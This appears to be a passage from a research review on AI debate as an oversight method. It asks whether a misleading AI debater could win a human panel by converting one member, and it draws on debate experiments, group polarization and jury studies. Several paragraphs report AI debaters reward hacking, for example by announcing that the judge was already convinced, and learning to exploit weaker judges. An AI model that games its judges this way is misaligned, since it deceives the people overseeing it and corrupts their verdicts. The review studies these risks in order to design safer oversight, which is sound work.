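Debate improved both groups of judges by about 7 points. Its lead over one-sided advice, shown in the last column, is three times as large for mainstream judges because one-sided advice made them worse and sceptical judges better. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

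An opposing debater made the most difference to judges who began with the correct answer but had low confidence in it. After one-sided advice, 41% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 27% of highly confident judges who also began correct. After a debate, the figures were 12% and 13%, while judges with middling confidence switched most often, at 20%. Low-confidence judges were therefore easier to mislead than highly confident ones after one-sided advice, but not noticeably so after a debate.

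In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, judges read finished debate transcripts and asked no questions, which is closer to the standard game. The topics were little-known scientific developments, such as mirror-image molecules. Among the 92 people who answered on the same point before and after reading a debate alone, 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it, while 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. Overall accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser instead. Their accuracy barely changed, ending at 49%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Chance could explain the gap between 58% and 49%, so the experiment is better evidence that debate helps than that it beats one-sided advice.

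Judges can be hard to persuade. Those who began with a false belief about the general topic were right only 44% of the time after reading the debate, which is worse than guessing.

A longer exchange may help weak judges in particular. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues trained AI systems using another AI as the judge. Without an opponent, the system learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was already convinced. With an opponent and one extra turn of rebuttal, training with a deliberately weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no extra turn. Nobody has shown that human judges benefit in the same way.

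Speaking order can make a rival debater less useful. In a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns. A debater who saves its appeal to Ines for the last speech gets no reply. If both sides write each round at the same time, neither has the advantage of speaking second within a round, but neither can answer what the other writes in the final round.

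### Does a credible member help both sides equally?

One reassuring argument about panels is that both debaters can court the same member. If Bo and Carla will follow Ines, they'll follow her whichever debater convinces her, so her influence can help the honest side as much as the misleading one. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the honest side should win her over more often, and her influence will do more good than harm.

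Even if this is right, and neither debater gains an unfair advantage, the panel becomes less reliable when the other four members simply follow Ines. Suppose each member, judging alone, picks the side she would favour after careful reflection 60% of the time. If the five members err independently, the majority will pick that side 68% of the time. If the other four follow Ines, the panel will pick it 60% of the time, as often as Ines would by herself.

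The bigger weakness is the assumption that both sides gain equally from tailoring their arguments to Ines. A misleading debater can invent whichever reason she would find most convincing, while an honest one has to choose among true reasons. Suppose the honest side wins her vote 60% of the time with plain arguments, which is odds of 3 to 2. If tailoring makes both cases twice as persuasive, the odds stay the same. If it makes the misleading case twice as persuasive but the honest one only a fifth more persuasive, the odds become 3.6 to 4, and the honest side wins her vote 47% of the time.

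Retelling could favor the misleading side even if Ines judges well. A false claim may fit in one memorable sentence, while the correction takes a paragraph that she half remembers. Suppose again that the honest side wins her over 60% of the time. She persuades the panel 80% of the time when she retells the misleading case, but only 50% of the time when she retells the honest one, and whenever she fails the verdict is a coin toss. The honest side then wins the panel just 49% of the time. If she persuaded the panel 80% of the time with either case, the honest side would win 58% of the time.

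In experiments on factual questions, truth has had an edge in the initial persuasion, though misleading arguments could still be easier to tailor or retell. When Rahman and colleagues gave judges a single adviser who disagreed with them, advisers with the right answer persuaded 75% of judges who had been wrong, and advisers with the wrong answer persuaded 51% of judges who had been right. Part of that gap may be because people who were right had better reasons to hold out. In the same paper, AI judges playing characters modelled on the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew which character they faced and 77.3% when they didn't. If tailoring had mainly helped the misleading side, knowing the character should have lowered accuracy. This is the most direct test of the symmetry argument so far, but the judges were AI models and the questions had answers that debaters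 could look up.

In the chats that Hackenburg and colleagues studied in 2026, inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those participants heard from only one side, so a rival might have caught the errors. But judges may still miss a trick when there is a rival. Very few of the judges in Liu and colleagues' debates noticed any bias in the debates.

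Training could make the problem worse because it rewards debaters for whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showing that a dishonest debater can win if judges make systematic errors. They also cite experiments in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI as judge. The answers became more accurate, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

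The symmetry argument is plausible for questions where the honest side can point to a source. It is weaker for questions of value, because debaters can argue for weighing things differently without making a false claim that a rival could refute. How well Ines would retell either side's case is unknown, because all of these experiments measured judges' decisions, not how well judges could repeat the arguments.

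### Judges who confer

Judges in published debate experiments have almost always decided alone, as everyone in the COVID-19 study did. The exception is Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, in which 127 people conferred in small groups. Very few changed their minds while talking, with 7 going from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. In a variant, each of 105 people conferred with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and 15 changed their minds. Each of those discussions included only one human, so nobody who changed their mind could then influence another person in the group.

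No published study seems to have had an AI persuade one member of a human group that then conferred. The experiment with small groups comes closest, but every member read the debate, the debaters knew nothing about any of them, and the results show how many people changed their answers but not who persuaded whom. The data are public, so someone could check whether the changes in each group followed one member's view, though with only 13 changes in all, the result would be weak evidence.

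## How does one member's view spread through a discussion?

Suppose an AI debater has convinced Ines, the retired nurse on the hospital panel, that younger patients should get the scarce treatment first. To change the verdict, her view has to spread to other members, such as Bo and Carla. Much of the evidence on how views spread comes from experiments with news. Some members of a group watch or read something persuasive, the group talks, and the researchers check whose opinions changed. The results depend heavily on who is in the group and what the others already know.

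### A new reason, or pressure to agree

Ines could persuade the others by giving them a reason they hadn't considered. She might say that many of the older patients on her former ward gave up this treatment halfway because they couldn't bear the side effects. If that convinces Bo, the result is called private acceptance.

She could also win Bo's vote without giving him any reason. If she speaks firmly and Carla nods, he may vote with them only because he doesn't want to hold everybody up, which is public compliance rather than agreement.

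Caillaud and Tirole's informational pivot fits neither description neatly. If Bo follows Ines because he trusts her judgement, he hasn't heard a new argument and nobody is pressuring him. He sincerely changes his mind, though he might struggle to defend his new view. An experimenter who only records opinions before and after a discussion can't tell this deference from persuasion by argument.

### Why like-minded groups go further

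People who already lean one way tend to lean further that way after a discussion. Psychologists call this group polarization. It was originally called "risky shift" because James Stoner first found it, in 1961, in groups that were considering risks, according to EBSCO's reference entry *Group Polarization*.

Pressure to agree doesn't explain this by itself, because it should pull people towards the middle of the group. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1936 experiment in which this happened. Muzafer Sherif asked people to say aloud how far a point of light was moving, and in a group they gave moderate answers even if their own judgements had been extreme. However, his participants weren't discussing the question to reach a consensus. Groups that do discuss something can end up with a more extreme view than any member held at the start.

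One of the two standard explanations is persuasive-arguments theory, which holds that members move because they hear reasons that are new to them. In a group that leans one way, most of those reasons support that side. Suppose there are six reasons for putting younger patients first and three against. Ana, Bo and Carla have each thought of two reasons for and one against, with no overlap, so each is mildly in favour. After they talk, each knows all nine reasons. Each now has three more reasons for than against, up from one, and favours the policy more strongly. If they had all thought of the same three reasons, they would have heard no new ones in the discussion.

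According to social comparison theory, people change their positions because they care how they compare with others. For example, a panel member named Ana thinks she cares more than most people about the young. When she learns that the other members care just as much, she takes a stronger position to stay ahead of them. She would do this even if she never heard their reasons.

For most groups, both theories predict the same thing. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (Vinokur and Burnstein, 1978) tested groups split into two camps of similar size, where the predictions differ. The camps should move apart if members mainly compare themselves with their own side, but closer together if members mainly respond to arguments, because each camp hears reasons it had been missing. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the camps moved much closer together. The groups' overall averages also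 made the usual shift towards an extreme, but that shift was small by comparison. The camps converged less on popular topics, which fits the argument theory if people had already heard most of the arguments about those topics.

Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that social comparison gives people a motive to shift their views and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone are enough. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

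Later work added repetition as a cause, separate from new reasons and comparison. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard the others talk about it. Members who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. If that holds on a panel, Ines will become surer of the debater's case each time she explains it, and Bo will too once he starts repeating her points.

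None of this automatically helps a debater who has convinced only one member, because polarization pushes a group in the direction it already leans. If Ana, Bo and Carla were already mildly in favour of the policy, Ines will probably help strengthen their support. If the other four lean against it, most of the reasons that come up will be against it, and the discussion may well bring Ines back to their side. A debater therefore gains most from a convert on a panel that is already half persuaded, or on one whose members trust the convert enough to set their own leaning aside. Jury research gives some idea of how often a minority wins over a majority that leans the other way.

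### Passing on a broadcast to people who missed it

The clearest evidence that discussion can spread persuasion to people who never met the persuader comes from an experiment on partisan news. In *No Need to Watch*, Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2017) tested whether channels with small audiences could influence the much larger number of people who don't watch them. They recruited 575 people and assigned some of them to discussion groups of about four. Half of each group watched 12 minutes of partisan news before the whole group talked for five or six minutes. Some groups came entirely from one party, and others mixed Democrats with Republicans. Other participants watched the news and didn't talk to anyone.

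| What participants did | Average movement in opinion (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Watched the news, no discussion | 0.88 |
| Didn't watch, but talked with viewers in a like-minded group | 1.74 |
| Didn't watch, but talked with viewers in a mixed group | 0.42 |

In like-minded groups, a short conversation with people who had seen the programme moved opinion by 1.74 points on a scale spanning six points, about twice as far as watching the programme did. In mixed groups, conversation moved opinion about a quarter as far.

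Participants reported their opinions privately, so public compliance probably doesn't explain most of the 1.74-point shift. Anyone who had only pretended to agree could have reported what she really thought. Some people may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said aloud, but that is unlikely to account for the whole shift. Most of them had probably come to believe the view they reported, at least for the time being.

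It is less clear why the second-hand version had a larger effect than the original. Viewers may have passed on only the most convincing parts. A fellow Democrat or Republican may also be easier to believe than a presenter. And a like-minded group tends to move further in its own direction even if no one has watched anything, so part of the 1.74 may be ordinary polarization. The three figures can't separate these explanations. If polarization caused most of the effect, the experiment is weaker evidence of how far a persuader's message spreads than it seems.

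How many votes a shift in average opinion changes also depends on where each member starts. Suppose panel members vote for a policy if they end up above 4 on the same scale. Bo starts at 3.7 and Carla at 2.5. If discussion raises each of them by 0.42, only Bo changes his vote, because Carla reaches only 2.92. If it raises them by 1.74, Carla reaches 4.24 and both change their votes. On a panel of five, Carla's vote could turn a 2–3 loss for the debater into a 3–2 win. Real people don't all move by the average amount, so a few might change their votes even when the average shift is small.

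The experiment also has fewer independent observations than its 575 participants, because people who talk to each other influence each other. In the discussion conditions it is better to count groups, and 575 people make at most 143 full groups of four. Druckman and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how much of this happens outside the laboratory.

### An experiment in which talk added nothing

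An earlier experiment by Druckman and Nelson had found no such amplification. Their 2003 paper *Framing and Deliberation* studied framing effects, in which people's opinions change with the side of an issue that a news story emphasises. Participants read one of two articles about a proposal to reform campaign finance. One presented it as a matter of free speech and the other as a matter of limiting special interests. Druckman and Nelson then measured the gap in opinion between the two groups of readers, where a wide gap meant that the articles still influenced people's opinions.

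Among people who didn't discuss what they had read, the gap was 0.75. Among those who talked only with people who had read the same version, it was 0.67, so discussion didn't strengthen the effect and may have weakened it slightly. In mixed groups, where some members had read each version, discussion cut the gap by four-fifths, to 0.15.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the doubling in the partisan news experiment, because the two figures come from different groups. The 1.74 points describe people who hadn't seen the programme and were hearing its arguments for the first time. The 0.67 describes people who had all read the article already, so they had little to learn from each other about it, like Ana, Bo and Carla when all three had thought of the same reasons. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts a large shift in the first group and a small one in the second.

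Shared politics could explain it as well. Everyone in a like-minded news group supported the same party, so they probably leaned the same way before the programme started, and they had a reason to want to agree with each other. Two people who had both read the free-speech article might still have disagreed about campaign finance, which would leave no common leaning for a discussion to push further. The experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which matters more. One useful test would be to have everyone in a same-party group watch the programme. If discussion then moved their opinions much further than watching had, shared politics would be the better explanation.

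The findings agree on mixed groups. In Vinokur and Burnstein's 1978 experiments, discussion brought students with opposing views closer together. In the campaign-finance experiment, discussion between people who had read opposing articles removed most of the articles' influence. In the news experiment, the effect on non-viewers was much weaker in groups that mixed opposing parties than in like-minded groups. This is the best-supported finding about how opinions spread in discussion, and it is reassuring for AI debate, which gives every judge opposing arguments by design.

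Panel members can read arguments from both sides and still share an outlook, which limits this reassurance. If all five members of the hospital panel happen to be parents of young children, they may behave like a like-minded group even after reading both debaters. Drawing the panel by lot makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, particularly when most of the public leans one way on the question.

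### What gets lost when people retell an argument

Messages also change as they pass from person to person. Taylor Carlson tested this in *Through the Grapevine* (2019) with a version of the game of telephone. She compared official reports with the news articles about them, and then with the messages people wrote to tell someone else about the articles. Much of the information in the reports was missing from the messages. In a second experiment, people who read a message someone had written about a news article learned less, on the whole, than people who read the article itself.

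People whose message came from someone both like-minded and knowledgeable were an exception. They learned as many facts as people who had read the article, but still came away with a different impression of the subject. On a question of values, that impression may largely decide a panel's vote.

Ines would count as knowledgeable on the hospital panel, so she might pass on the facts intact, but she would also pass on her sense of which facts matter. If she describes a student who died waiting and only briefly mentions that most older patients do well on the treatment, Bo may end up with a lopsided picture even if everything she says is true.

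Unlike Carlson's message-readers, who didn't have the original, Bo has read the transcript himself, and so have the other three. Suppose each of the five members has a 40% chance of remembering the rebuttal to a misleading argument. If they remember independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 92%. But someone also has to bring it up. If each person who remembers the rebuttal has a 50% chance of mentioning it, the panel hears it 67% of the time. That is still well above the 40% chance that a person judging alone would remember it.

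So discussion can restore what one member's retelling leaves out, as long as people are willing to contradict her. The second calculation makes a generous assumption about that willingness. If members are less willing to speak up after a nurse has given her opinion, and each person who remembers the rebuttal mentions it only one time in five, the panel hears it 34% of the time. In that case, the members might have done better to rely on their own notes without discussing the debate.

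### Watching someone else come round

People might also be easier to persuade after seeing someone like them change their mind. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person had a text conversation with an AI persuader about healthy eating. In three of the four conditions, a second AI agent named Yuu played a fellow listener in the chat. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two of these conditions it agreed with the persuader in the third of five turns, and in the other it never agreed.

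When Yuu accepted the argument, participants found the persuader more persuasive and changed their own attitudes more. Their acceptance rose when Yuu gave in. The change was greatest when Yuu and the participant had first chatted in a friendly way, without the persuader, about something like sleep or exercise. An unpersuaded Yuu had the opposite effect, reducing attitude change.

This experiment is the closest to the worry about Ines, because an AI did the persuading and the person being persuaded could see someone in her own position accept the case. A colleague who shared your doubts this morning but now says she has thought it over and changed her mind is hard to dismiss as a partisan. Sasaki and Inaba cite earlier research by Fujiwara and colleagues in which adding persuaders made people feel left out and less willing to agree. A converted listener may avoid that problem because she doesn't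 look like another persuader.

Sasaki and Inaba interpret the result as conformity, but arguments may also have played a part. The Yuu that was never persuaded had instructions to question or object to what the persuader said. The Yuu that was persuaded stopped objecting in the third turn and started saying what it liked about the idea, so participants with that version probably heard more reasons for the advice and fewer against it. Those reasons, rather than a wish to go along with a companion, may explain some of the difference. A version in which Yuu said only "I agree" or "I don't agree" would be a cleaner test of conformity.

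Other features of the experiment probably made Yuu's change of mind unusually noticeable. Before the conversation, participants practised judging whether Yuu had accepted an argument, and they had to get at least seven out of ten right to pass. Few people do this kind of practice before a meeting. The subject was also an easy one, because the persuader was recommending regular or balanced meals to people who had rated their own eating habits as middling or worse, and nobody argued the other side.

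It is also uncertain how well an AI companion stands in for a human one. Sasaki and Inaba review earlier studies with conflicting results on whether people conform to machines at all. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity when robots only stated their opinions, but Salomons and colleagues did find it with a group of robots. If people generally give a machine's opinion less weight than a person's, a human convert such as Ines would have a stronger effect than Yuu did. She would also have a reputation on the panel, and the others would have spent an afternoon with her before the vote.

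Yuu's stubbornness suggests that visible disagreement matters as much as visible agreement. If Ines says she has changed her mind, and Carla immediately says she read the same pages and hasn't changed hers, Bo sees that the pages persuaded one person but not the other. Nobody has tested this combination of agreement and disagreement with an AI persuader.

### When everyone has read both debaters

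A panel judging an AI debate differs from all of these groups in ways that mostly make it harder for one member's view to spread. In the partisan news experiment, half of each group had watched the programme, so a group of four had two viewers who could back each other up and fill in what the other forgot. Ines would be one person among five, with nobody to support her until she had won someone over. There is no good way to scale the 1.74 points down to her situation, because one viewer could have half the effect of two or almost none.

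The discussion also lasts only five or six minutes, much less than a panel would probably want for a serious question. More time would give Ines more chances to repeat her case and Carla more chances to find what is wrong with it. Moderated citizen forums, which often run for days, are also a different setting.

The most important difference is that every panel member has read both debaters. The people who moved by 1.74 points hadn't seen the programme, so almost anything the viewers told them about it was news. Bo has already read the debater's argument and the rival's answer. If new arguments mainly drive opinion in a discussion, as Vinokur and Burnstein held, Ines can't move him far by repeating the transcript. That may be why so few people changed their answers in Carro and colleagues' small groups, whose members had all read the debate before they conferred. Those groups were answering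 factual questions, however, and people may be more open to each other's views on how to weigh one patient's needs against another's.

Bo would still hear some new reasons from Ines. He may have skimmed the passage that convinced her, and she would have more to point out if the transcript were long or technical. She can also add things that neither debater wrote, such as her memories of the ward. Her story about side effects might be the sort of knowledge that makes a panel worth having, but it might also be unrepresentative, and no debater is there to say so. The other members can't check the story in the transcript, so they have to decide whether to believe her.

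Reading both sides does less to protect Bo from deference or pressure, since neither depends on his hearing anything new. If he finished the transcript feeling that both debaters had a point, he may be more inclined to let a nurse settle it. A close debate could leave several members feeling the same way. Shared reading would then have ruled out most of the arguments Ines could have used, but made the panel more willing to follow her without one.

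In a full persuasion cascade, Bo, once convinced, would also help convince Dev. The averages from the news experiments don't show who persuaded whom, so we can't tell from them whether someone convinced by another member is as persuasive as that member. Dev may discount Bo's support if he can see that Bo is only following Ines. Or he may count it as a second opinion, so that one member's judgement starts to look like agreement among several.

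## How often does one member turn a whole panel?

Juries are the best-documented panels that hear two advocates and then confer. Most juries vote at least once before they agree, so researchers can compare the first ballot with the final verdict. This comparison shows how often one or two jurors win over a group that leans the other way, though it can't show how people respond to AI debaters.

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots in 225 trials by interviewing jurors. The side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies from 1955 to 1999 and found that the figure was about 90% for both real juries and mock juries, which decide simulated trials.

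Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2003), in *The Hung Jury*, reported similar results from felony trials in four American courts. Of 89 juries that began with a strong majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 that began with a strong majority for acquittal, 3 convicted. The minority won in 14 of the 160 juries, or 9%.

Those minorities could include as many as four of the twelve jurors. The counts that Devine and colleagues pooled from many studies, mostly of mock juries, are a better guide to how minorities of one or two fare.

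| Minority on the first ballot | Number of juries | Minority won | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of six, for acquittal | 164 | 5 (3%) | 23 (14%) |
| One of six, for conviction | 193 | 1 (0.5%) | 14 (7%) |
| Two of six, for acquittal | 365 | 72 (20%) | 129 (35%) |
| Two of six, for conviction | 344 | 12 (3.5%) | 59 (17%) |
| One of twelve, for either verdict | 37 | 0 | 3 (8%) |
| Two of twelve, for either verdict | 31 | 0 | 7 (23%) |

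A lone juror turned a jury of six in 6 of 357 cases, or 1.7%. Two jurors did it in 84 of 709 cases, or 12%. Minorities of one or two never won on juries of twelve, but there were only 68 such juries, so the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

The majority's success is partly due to the evidence. Strong evidence tends to produce a large majority before the jurors deliberate, and it still favours that side when they discuss it.

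A minority might do even worse on an AI debate panel that decides by majority. If a jury has to be unanimous, the majority can't outvote a dissenter and has to keep talking to her. When the US Supreme Court allowed non-unanimous verdicts in 1972, Justice William Douglas objected that a jury could stop deliberating as soon as it had enough votes, before the dissenters had a chance to persuade anyone. A debate panel could also stop before Ines, the retired nurse, had a chance to persuade the others.

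First ballots can miss early influence. In the trials Hans and colleagues studied, about four in ten jurors said their jury first voted midway through deliberations or later. If a respected juror had already persuaded several others by then, she would be counted only as part of the majority.

### From a first split to a verdict

In 1973, James Davis introduced the social decision scheme, a table that gives the probability of each verdict for every possible split in a jury's first vote. Researchers can test a scheme by comparing the verdicts it predicts with those that juries reach. The scheme with the most support was "a two-thirds majority wins, otherwise acquit", though it fits Devine and colleagues' pooled counts only roughly.

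The probability of a given verdict is the probability of each first split times the probability of that verdict after that split, added up over all the splits. If each of six jurors independently has an even chance of favouring conviction, they will split 3–3 in 20 cases out of 64. In the pooled counts, juries that started 3–3 convicted 15% of the time, so that split contributes 20/64 × 0.15, or about 0.05, to the probability of conviction. Adding the other six splits gives a 25% chance of conviction, a 50% chance of acquittal and a 25% chance of no verdict, so acquittal is twice as likely as conviction even though each juror is equally likely to favour either.

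Jurors who favour acquittal have more influence than an equal number who favour conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric Influence in Mock Jury Deliberation*, combined the results of 12 studies. An initial two-thirds majority won 94% of the time when it favoured acquittal, but only 67% of the time when it favoured conviction. The burden of proof is a likely reason, because someone arguing for acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

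It is less clear that real juries favor acquittal in this way. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, looked for the asymmetry in actual trials and didn't find it, and a few other field studies found none or the reverse. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, responded that biased coding of the data may have affected these studies' results. In the trials Hans and colleagues studied, minorities for acquittal won more often than minorities for conviction (12% against 4%), but with only 14 reversals the difference could be due to chance. An AI debate panel would not favor one side in this way unless its rules made one answer the default.

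In the pooled counts, one more supporter seems to make the most difference on a jury of six when two members already favor acquittal. Juries acquitted 3% of the time with one member for acquittal, 20% with two, 52% with three, 79% with four and 92% with five. Adding a third supporter goes with a rise of 32 percentage points, compared with only 3 for the first. Some of these differences come from the evidence, because juries with more votes for acquittal had probably heard a weaker prosecution case.

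### Jurors who would have decided otherwise alone

A verdict can be unanimous even when some jurors aren't convinced. For *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans (2009) analysed questionnaires that asked 3,497 jurors in the same four courts what verdict they would have reached as "a one-person jury". In 38% of the juries, at least one member would have decided differently from the jury as a whole. Other ways of measuring the jury's verdict raise this to 46% or 54%.

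The paper's abstract says that over a third of jurors would have voted against their jury's decision, but the paper counts 351 such jurors, or 10%. More than a third of juries had at least one such juror, and usually only one or two. Of these dissenters, 269 went along with the others and 82 held out, leaving their juries without a verdict.

Some of the 269 are examples of public compliance, but probably not all. A juror might think the law is unfair and still vote as it requires. Others may have misread the question and reported their views from before deliberation. More than 40% of those who went along said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of the other jurors, so discussion had at least some effect on their views.

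Jurors comply with the majority, which could eventually help a persuasive debater. But if Ines is the only panel member who agrees with the debater, the pressure to comply works against her until she has won over enough of the others to make the remaining opponents feel outnumbered.

### What makes a lone dissenter effective

An ally makes it much easier to hold out against a group. Waters and Hans point to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people were most likely to go along with a group when nobody else took their side. Kalven and Zeisel saw a similar pattern in hung juries. Even when only one or two jurors held out to the end, more had usually shared their view at the start.

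An experiment by Kameda and Sugimori (1995), described by Devine and colleagues, showed that it can matter a great deal whether allies find each other. Mock juries of six considered a death penalty case, with four members on one side and two on the other. Half of the juries first met in groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person. The juries that met as a whole from the start usually chose death, while those that began in smaller groups never did and mostly failed to agree. A convert who has one known supporter on the panel may therefore help a debater much more than a convert who is alone.

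Confidence helps a dissenter resist the others, but there is less evidence that it helps her persuade them. In Waters and Hans's data, dissenting jurors who held out had been slightly more certain at the first vote than those who went along (5.6 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale), and the difference remained after controlling for other factors. But the holdouts also felt that they had less influence on the discussion (4.0 against 4.5). Holding out can block a unanimous verdict, but on a panel that needs only five votes out of nine, it doesn't change the result unless somebody else changes sides.

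A dissenter probably needs arguments to change other people's votes. Stasser and colleagues (1984) set up mock juries with a two-thirds majority and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the other side. How far jurors changed their minds depended on how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not on how many people had initially favoured it. Devine and colleagues take this as a sign that majorities usually win by having more to say rather than by exerting more pressure. An AI debater can supply Ines with plenty of arguments, but the rest of the panel has read them too, along with the rival's replies.

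A juror with a prepared case can take over a discussion. Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, had to drop one of her 20 mock juries because a member dominated the deliberations with arguments from the script of *12 Angry Men*, a play in which a single juror wins over the other eleven. The member had recently starred in an amateur production of it.

Once one person changes sides, others may follow. Norbert Kerr found in 1981 that the first change of vote in a mock jury predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did. Juries tended to move slowly at first, then faster, and they rarely reversed direction. This pattern could come from a persuasion cascade or from everyone gradually finding the same argument convincing. For Ines, it suggests that winning over a first colleague is worth more than one vote.

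### A panel of nine

Suppose the hospital panel now has nine members, and five votes decide. One of the two debaters is misleading, and each member independently has a 0.4 probability of siding with it. The misleading debater will win 27% of the time. The table shows how often it wins if it is certain to convince Ines, depending on how the discussion affects the other eight.

| Situation | Probability that each of the others backs the misleading debater | Debater's chance of winning |
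|---|---|---|
| No certain convert | 0.4 | 27% |
| Ines is convinced but stays silent | 0.4 | 41% |
| Ines's arguments spread | 0.5 | 64% |
| Discussion corrects the error | 0.3 | 19% |

These inputs are assumptions, but the example shows how much the result depends on the discussion. Ines's vote alone adds 14 percentage points to the debater's chance of winning. If her arguments also raise each other member's probability of voting for the debater from 0.4 to 0.5, that adds another 23 points. But if her arguments lead the others to find the mistake, and their probabilities fall to 0.3, the debater does worse than it would without a certain convert. A fall to 0.34 is enough to cancel the benefit of her vote.

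If discussion spread the error on half of all panels and corrected it on the other half, the debater would win 42% of the time, about as often as if Ines had said nothing. So the danger of letting a panel confer depends on how much more often discussion spreads the error than corrects it.

Jury research gives no general answer to how often one member turns a whole panel. Ellsworth describes the optimistic case, where jurors compare what they remember and discard one another's mistakes. Devine and colleagues conclude that juries are fairly good at catching their members' factual errors but often misunderstand the law even after discussing it. A 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller found that deliberation could remove jurors' biases. But deliberation created a bias in MacCoun (1990), *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, where the defendant's looks made no difference to mock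 jurors' judgements until they had talked. They then became more lenient towards an attractive defendant.

The example treats the other eight members as independent even after they have talked. In a cascade they would tend to move together, so results would be more extreme than those in the table. On some panels almost all of them would follow Ines, and on others almost all would reject her view.

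A convert's value also depends on how the others already lean. When each of them has a 0.4 probability of backing the debater, exactly four of the eight will do so 23% of the time, and Ines then has the pivotal vote. Another 28% of the time only three will, so she has to win over one person. In 32% of cases two or fewer will, and she has to win over at least two. (In the remaining 17%, the debater has five votes without her.)

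Now suppose the panel leans heavily against the debater, with each member having only a 0.2 probability of backing it. The debater wins 2% of the time with no convert, and 6% with one who is certain to back it but stays silent. If Ines also raises the other members' probabilities by 0.1, as before, to 0.3, the debater wins 19% of the time. On the more evenly divided panel, a convert with the same influence raises the debater's chance of winning from 27% to 64%. A lone convert matters most when the panel is already nearly split, and the jury counts follow the same pattern.

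### How far guilt resembles values

Verdicts on guilt already involve some value judgements. Jurors must decide how much doubt is reasonable, and their view of the law can affect their vote. In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2004) found that jurors' beliefs about whether the law was fair affected their first votes in some places but not in others. The dissenting jurors in Waters and Hans's study also thought the law in their case was less fair than other jurors did.

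But discussion may do less to correct a misleading argument about values than one about facts. Whether a defendant committed the act is a question of fact, and someone who remembers the testimony better can correct a juror who misremembers it. If Ines thinks that a young patient's lost years count for more than an older patient's long wait, nobody can correct her by checking the transcript.

A value question also constrains the panel's answer less. Kalven and Zeisel proposed that jurors follow the evidence when it clearly favours one side, and that other influences have more effect when it doesn't. Devine and colleagues found support for this in several later studies, where factors such as pretrial publicity had the most effect in cases with moderately strong evidence. A hard question of values may resemble those close cases more than the one-sided trials that help produce the 90% figure.

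Two other jury tasks are closer to a judgement about values. One is deciding how much money an injured person should receive, since no fact settles what a year of pain is worth. A single juror does seem to have extra influence over the amount. In two experiments, researchers planted people in mock juries to argue for particular amounts, and both times they reported that the foreperson, who leads the discussion, influenced the award. Another study found a correlation of 0.44 between the amount the foreperson favoured beforehand and the jury's final award. Part of that correlation would exist even if the foreperson had no extra influence, because all the jurors had heard the same evidence. Devine and colleagues found no study in which forepersons had unusual influence over whether the defendant was liable.

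Juries in death penalty cases also make a moral choice when they decide the sentence. In the *Hastings Law Journal*, Sundby describes how a majority that favours death wins over jurors holding out for life. The majority first forms a united front, then "educates" and isolates the holdouts. On a panel judging an AI debate, a member persuaded by the AI could face the same pressure if they began in the minority, or help to apply it if they joined a small majority.

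## Does independent voting prevent the spread, and what does it cost?

On a jury, a persuaded member can persuade the others only through discussion. Independent voting removes that step, because Bo and Carla can't defer to Ines or give in to a majority if they never hear what anyone else thinks.

Independent voting doesn't change the debater's direct influence on each member. A debater that has convinced Ines still gets her vote, and in the nine-member example her vote alone raised the debater's chances from 27% to 41%. The debater also gets the votes of everyone else who fell for the same argument, and counting votes can't correct that.

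### What a count of separate votes can do

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority will be right. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote between two answers, one of which is correct, and each person has a probability p of choosing it. The probability that the majority chooses it is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k members are right. With three members this comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p), because either all three are right or exactly two are. If p is 0.6, P is 0.648.

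Condorcet's result requires competence, meaning that each member's chance of being right, p, is above one half, and independence, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both hold, a larger panel is more reliable, and the majority's chance of being right, P, approaches 1 as the panel grows. If p is below one half, extra voters make the majority less likely to be right, and the best panel has one member.

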